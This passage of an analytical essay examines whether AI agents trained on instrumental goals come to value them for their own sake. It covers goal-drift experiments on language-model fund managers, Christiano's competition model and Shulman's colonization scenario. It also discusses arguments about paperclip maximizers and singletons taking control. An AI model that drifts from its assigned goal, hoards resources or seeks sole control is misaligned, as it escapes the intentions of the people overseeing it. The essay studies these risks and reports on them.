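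The choice of reward can also affect how far ahead an agent learns to look. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) reports experiments on transformers, the type of network behind language models. Rewarding the final outcome produced behaviour closest to full planning, while rewarding immediate progress made behaviour more short-sighted.

### Whether means become ends in training

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, as humans did. They also allow that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own desires related to gathering information. If so, training may rarely produce a pure paperclip maximizer, though this wouldn't refute the tractability thesis.

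Something like it happens in simple games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent in a maze that needed a key to open each chest and got a reward for each one it opened. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to pick up a key. When the researchers reversed the numbers, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of the keys it was already carrying. In the terms of Yudkowsky's chain, the agent had learned the unconditional subgoal.

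More varied training can prevent this. In another game, from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes gathered too many shields and too few apples in longer episodes. One trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like an agent trained on the full 200 steps.

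*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Without the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key, but it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs. An association between keys and games may also explain this behaviour, without any desire for keys.

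Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked for early signs of means becoming ends in language models managing a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each model the goal of reducing emissions but told it to maximize profit first, as a step towards that goal. The model had to notice when the fund reached a set size, then start buying low-emission stocks and sell the others. The researchers ran each setting 20 times and scored drift from the goal on a scale of 0 to 1, with separate scores for buying the wrong stocks and for failing to sell them.

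All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for buying the wrong stocks was zero in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps, and it showed slight drift only in failing to sell. The models were generally worse at selling old investments than at buying the right new ones.

Arike and colleagues tried to find out why. When they replaced the profit phase with one long message of repeated text, most models drifted much less, so the length of the record wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. The researchers think the models were mostly copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although they call this evidence only suggestive. A model that copies its old trades hasn't necessarily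 come to want profit for its own sake. The goals also came from written instructions, so the experiment gives little evidence about what months of training would do.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and swapped the goals, making emissions reduction the temporary step and profit the final goal. The newer models consistently noticed when to switch, and most drifted little by the end, though Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were exceptions. The researchers also let GPT-4o mini run the fund through a 32-step first phase and the ten steps after it, then had another model take over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks. This looks more like trouble carrying out a goal than like adopting a new one.

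*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested versions of OLMo-3, an open language model, from different stages of reinforcement learning. After 200 steps, the number of test tasks on which the model pursued convergent instrumental goals had risen by a net 16. By the end of training, it was 10 below where it had started. So this training didn't steadily strengthen the behaviour, but the test can't show whether the model pursued these goals as means or as ends.

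If training did turn a means into an end, it isn't clear that a smarter agent would turn it back. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with a built-in drive to explore might replace it with the more efficient value-of-information calculation. But they describe another AI that wants only titanium cubes and refuses to become happy, because a happier version of itself would make fewer cubes. An AI that wanted exploration for its own sake could likewise refuse the replacement because it would expect to explore less afterwards. They limit their prediction to AIs that don't already prefer the emotional way of exploring, which excludes agents for which the means has fully become an end.

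## Whether competition favours agents that want resources for their own sake

Yudkowsky's argument about helpers covers only the agents that a paperclip maximizer would build. He doesn't discuss the case where someone else builds hoarders and the paperclip maximizer has to compete with them. A small difference in efficiency could matter a lot there, because an agent that falls slightly further behind every year may end up with nothing.

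### Where a gap in efficiency could come from

In the comments on Arbital's orthogonality page, Paul Christiano, who held orthogonality to a stricter standard than Yudkowsky did, described three possible sources of such a gap.

A powerful agent may contain many processes, and some of them may be better at spreading themselves than at serving the agent's goal, so the agent has to keep suppressing them. If every competent agent must do this, agents that want resources for their own sake must spend the same effort on it as others. But Christiano suggested that an agent with very simple values, such as reproducing and expanding its influence, might spend less effort suppressing these processes and let competitive pressure reshape its character.

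Another possible source is what Christiano called sensory optimization. Some useful algorithms may work by improving the agent's own sense data, such as a reward signal, and an agent might need a constant fraction of its resources to redirect those algorithms towards something in the outside world. That fraction wouldn't shrink as the agent grew, so the agent's efficiency would never approach 100%. Christiano thought this might be the internal struggle described in different words. The problem would also affect a hoarder that wanted actual steel, so it favours agents that want a signal over hoarders.

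His last suggestion conflicts directly with Yudkowsky's picture of an agent that lays rails without thinking about what the titanium is for. Perhaps nobody can aim general-purpose behaviour at an arbitrary goal unless the goal is already built into that behaviour. Every sizeable part of the system would then need its own copy of the goal, and complex goals would take up more room. Christiano imagined a system that devotes only 0.0000001% of its storage to its goal. At that rate, a part would need at least 10¹⁵ bytes to hold a copy of a million-byte goal. A short pointer to a goal stored elsewhere would save space, but it could still be longer than the simplest goals.

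This would be worse for human values than for paperclips, since human values presumably take much longer to write down. Christiano expected that human values would be more likely to lose out than paperclips if orthogonality failed, and he thought most of the plausible ways it could fail would be bad.

Arbital's main evidence on the other side comes from mathematical descriptions of agents with unlimited computing power, which can be given any utility function. By early 2017, researchers had also described agents that could reason about themselves and keep their goals, although the computing time they needed grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. Arbital argues that a critic must therefore explain why engineers could make such designs practical for some goals but not for others. Christiano agreed that orthogonality probably holds for unbounded agents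 but replied that this has no bearing on efficiency. A critic who accepts that a practical paperclip maximizer could be built can still expect it to be a few per cent less efficient than an agent that wants resources for their own sake.

### What a 5% handicap costs

Yudkowsky asked whether an agent with human values and 95% efficiency would be at much of a disadvantage in colonizing other galaxies or in a struggle for control of the world. Christiano called such a loss regrettable but not catastrophic, and offered a toy model in which two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world.

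In the model, each project's productivity varies randomly by about a factor of two. Its natural logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of ln 2, or about 0.693. The difference between two such logarithms has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.693 ≈ 0.980. A 5% handicap shifts that difference by ln 0.95 ≈ −0.051, about a twentieth of a standard deviation, so the handicapped project still wins about 48% of the time.

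Christiano noted that the disadvantage would grow if the randomness averaged out over time. Suppose the projects compete over many independent rounds and each round multiplies what they have. After *n* rounds the handicap has grown *n* times, but the typical effect of luck has grown only √*n* times. The chance that the handicapped project is ahead then falls as follows:

| Rounds | 5% handicap | 1% handicap |
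|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | about 50% |
| 100 | 30% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 37% |
| 10,000 | almost zero | 15% |

Whether 95% is good enough depends on how long the competition lasts. If an early leader can stop everyone else, the contest is closer to a single round and luck mostly decides it. If rivals compete for thousands of rounds, even a 1% handicap is serious. The extension also assumes that the handicap never shrinks and that the rounds are independent. The rounds would not be independent if a project kept the benefits of one lucky breakthrough, and luck would then matter for longer.

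Christiano added that a handicap would matter more with more competitors and less with greater variation in productivity. Taking his other views into account, he estimated the loss at perhaps tenths of a percent, and he hoped that even slight coordination between the world's projects could avoid it. He worried more about people arguing that an approach is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. Partly for that reason, he preferred to aim for efficiency approaching 100%.

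### Locusts and Eudaimonians

In 2012, Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI and the long-term future, imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start colonizing an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they can also expand at nearly full speed and wait to start creating those happy lives until they have reached the most distant accessible galaxies.

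The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions for what to do afterwards. But any self-replicating probe already needs an AI, star charts and a vast store of technical knowledge, and the instructions might add only a billionth to that. Data storage would make up little of the probe's mass compared with its engines, fuel and factories. Shulman guessed that the extra load might slow travel by a trillionth. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year, and a few meteorite impacts could easily matter more. In the toy model, a handicap of a trillionth would take about 10²⁴ rounds to reduce the handicapped side's chance of winning to 16%.

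The argument holds only if the reachable universe is limited. In endless space, even an advantage of a trillionth would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything. In our universe, distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach them, so the race ends after a few billion light-years.

It also needs goals that survive copying. Animals mutate in every generation, but computers can compare several copies of a file and correct the errors, so Shulman expected meaningful mutations to be far rarer.

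The last requirement is patience. The Eudaimonians must spend resources as wastefully as the Locusts while this still helps them expand, even if that means taking whole solar systems apart for fuel. They must then stop when little is left to claim. Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about how competing colonizers might burn up the "cosmic commons", agreed with the reasoning in a comment but said the strategy would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

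Another commenter doubted that settled systems could hold off attackers without spending all their resources on defence. Shulman replied that interstellar distances are large and that the settlers could at least quickly use up their resources on computation. The same commenter asked why anyone would pay to launch probes that create happiness for strangers. Shulman thought people would find it even harder to get excited about launching Locusts.

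Shulman's comparison is the best case for the tractability thesis under competition, because the two civilizations do nearly the same things until the race is over. But the trillionth is a guess about the weight of a stored file, and it would be far too low if Christiano is right that a goal has to shape a system's behaviour at every level. The probes also start out with mature technology, so the comparison can't show who would win an earlier struggle on one planet.

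### Intelligence as the thing that wins

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted on LessWrong by lumpenspace in April 2026, makes a more ambitious selection argument. The essay mentions the tractability thesis as the standard defence of paperclip maximizers. Lumpenspace concedes that an agent can seek resources purely as a means, but argues that this does not settle which agents survive, because competition also tests whether an agent's motives hold up when it reflects on them, when its concepts change and when it meets something nobody foresaw.

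Lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't make anyone kind, but disputes that realistic training, self-modification and competition would leave such an agent in charge. Lumpenspace predicts that the winners will have goals that depend directly on becoming more intelligent, keeping their options open and understanding the world better.

Lumpenspace argues that intelligence helps in every niche, unlike a claw, which helps an animal in only one. On this view, a system that fills the universe with copies of one thing has stopped improving, so better systems will overrun it. By the same reasoning, a resource hoarder that only piled up steel would also lose.

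The idea comes from Nick Land, a British philosopher associated with accelerationism, which welcomes runaway technological change. Land holds that nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating instrumental ones, and that an AI devoted to improving its own intelligence would outcompete any AI tied to an outside goal. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* illustrates the disagreement with the pursuit of wealth. An orthogonalist objects that maximizing resources for their own sake puts a means in the place of an end, while Land disputes that any higher end exists.

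Land also rewrote a thought experiment that Arbital uses to explain why agents keep their goals. In Arbital's version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders and doesn't want them. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't predict without taking it.

This suggests that the paperclip maximizer would have a real disadvantage. If every large gain in intelligence came with such a risk, it would have to refuse some gains or spend time making them safe, while an agent that wanted only intelligence could accept them all. But it's unclear how often gains in intelligence would be like Land's pill. An agent might be able to test a change on a copy of itself first, or improve in steps small enough to check.

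Lumpenspace offers human history as weak evidence that goals broaden as minds improve. Evolution gave us a taste for exploring and for winning status, and we ended up with rockets and category theory. But this doesn't look much like convergence on intelligence, because people have also used their intelligence to pursue chess, monastic life and animal welfare, all of which the essay lists as examples.

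### Keeping a goal while concepts change

The essay's most direct challenge to the tractability thesis is still the difficulty of translating "paperclip" into each new theory of physics. An early commenter on Arbital's orthogonality page gave a good example. Suppose a paperclip maximizer learns that static electricity can also hold papers together. The original goal may not settle whether a static charge counts as a paperclip, and a more advanced physics would raise stranger questions.

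Lumpenspace adds that the agent must keep caring about paperclips after learning that it does so only because of an accident in its training. It must also reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and defend its territory against rivals that don't have these problems.

Part of this argument comes from Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Her "obliqueness thesis" rejects both strong orthogonality and the idea that all goals converge on one as intelligence increases. She argues that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed. A utility function has to describe outcomes in terms of some theory of what exists, and smarter agents adopt better theories. She knows of no satisfactory way to translate an old goal into a new theory.

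She also points out that we can't always separate beliefs from values by watching what an agent does. Suppose one person thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely. Another thinks rain has a probability of 2/3 but cares half as much about what happens when it rains. If a choice is worth R in rain and S in sunshine to the first person, its expected utility is ½R + ½S for the first person and ⅔ × ½R + ⅓S, or ⅓R + ⅓S, for the second. The second total is always two-thirds of the first, so they make the same choices. Since intelligence clearly affects beliefs, Taylor doubts that it could leave values untouched. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, because a defender could reply that values and some part of beliefs both stay fixed.

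Taylor takes a weaker position than Land. She guesses that intelligence and values are about three degrees away from being perfectly aligned, but admits she doesn't know what the number would measure. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, replied that alignment matters as much as ever if mature superintelligences can still end up with different values.

Several commenters on the 2026 essay thought it was attacking a view that nobody holds. One pointed out that people who expect alignment to be hard already believe that keeping a goal through such changes takes careful work. Another observed that physics students don't change their taste in art after a course in quantum mechanics, although the course overturns their picture of reality. Lumpenspace objected that a course doesn't make students vastly more intelligent. The commenter answered that, in that case,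 greater intelligence must be what alters goals, rather than the change of concepts the essay describes.

The essay lists observations that would count against its argument, such as self-modifying systems that keep arbitrary goals without drifting, or rigid agents that regularly beat intelligence-seekers in complex environments. It includes no experiments that test for either.

### What can exist and what survives

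The most common objection in the replies was that orthogonality is about which designs are possible. One commenter argued that even the strong form is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch, in a universe without competitors. Some goals are obviously more likely than others to emerge from competition, and the commenter saw no conflict between this and orthogonality. Lumpenspace replied that the absence of competitors was the point in dispute.

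The commenter is right about the definition, but that doesn't settle the argument. In the toy model, a paperclip maximizer that just meets Yudkowsky's 95% standard has only a 5% chance of being ahead after 1,000 rounds.

According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, some writers defend the claim that intelligence and bad motives *can* go together, then argue as if the two had almost no relationship in practice. A commenter on the 2026 essay quoted a poll in which 14 of 16 respondents thought the orthogonality thesis implied no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and terminal goals. The tractability thesis doesn't support that reading. It implies only that competition has little difference in *efficiency* to select on, if the gap is as small as Yudkowsky thinks.

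Another group of respondents accepted that selection matters but doubted that it favours intelligence. Thinking uses energy, so competition should also select against agents that think more than they need to. Ants are very successful without being clever. One commenter on the essay suggested that small programs that copy themselves quickly might do even better than ants, because they could take useful mechanisms from one another. Another thought the most likely survivors of a race through space might be probes with just enough intelligence to copy themselves and use up whatever they find.

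Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with us for the cosmos, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Someone else pointed out that the species that thinks most has ended up with most of the resources on Earth. Taylor expected a mixture of simple and highly intelligent agents, since a large fleet of probes is little use with a bad military strategy. But if needless intelligence is a handicap, an agent that wants unlimited intelligence is also at a disadvantage to a paperclip maximizer, which would acquire only as much as it could use.

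### If one agent wins early

Competition might also stop if a singleton emerged, meaning a single agent or government that controls everything at the highest level. A paperclip maximizer that became a singleton would have no outside rivals. Lumpenspace calls this the strongest objection to the essay and admits that it could happen. But a singleton would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict, so it would need to be highly intelligent.

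This is true, but it gives a paperclip maximizer a reason to seek intelligence as a means, as the tractability thesis implies it would. To defeat the thesis, lumpenspace would have to show that a singleton that wants intelligence only to make paperclips is much worse at staying in control than one that wants intelligence for its own sake.

In the comments, lumpenspace compared a singleton to Rome and the British Empire, which each dominated a smaller world but did not escape selection. The British Empire was highly inventive, then stagnated and broke up, and its former parts kept competing. A singleton could fail in the same way if its parts developed their own goals, which is close to Christiano's worry about processes that spread inside an agent.

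But a digital singleton, unlike an empire, could copy its goals exactly into every part of itself and keep checking the copies against one another, as Shulman proposed for the probes. These checks would detect a changed file, but not a part of the system that had the right file and had come to interpret "paperclip" differently.
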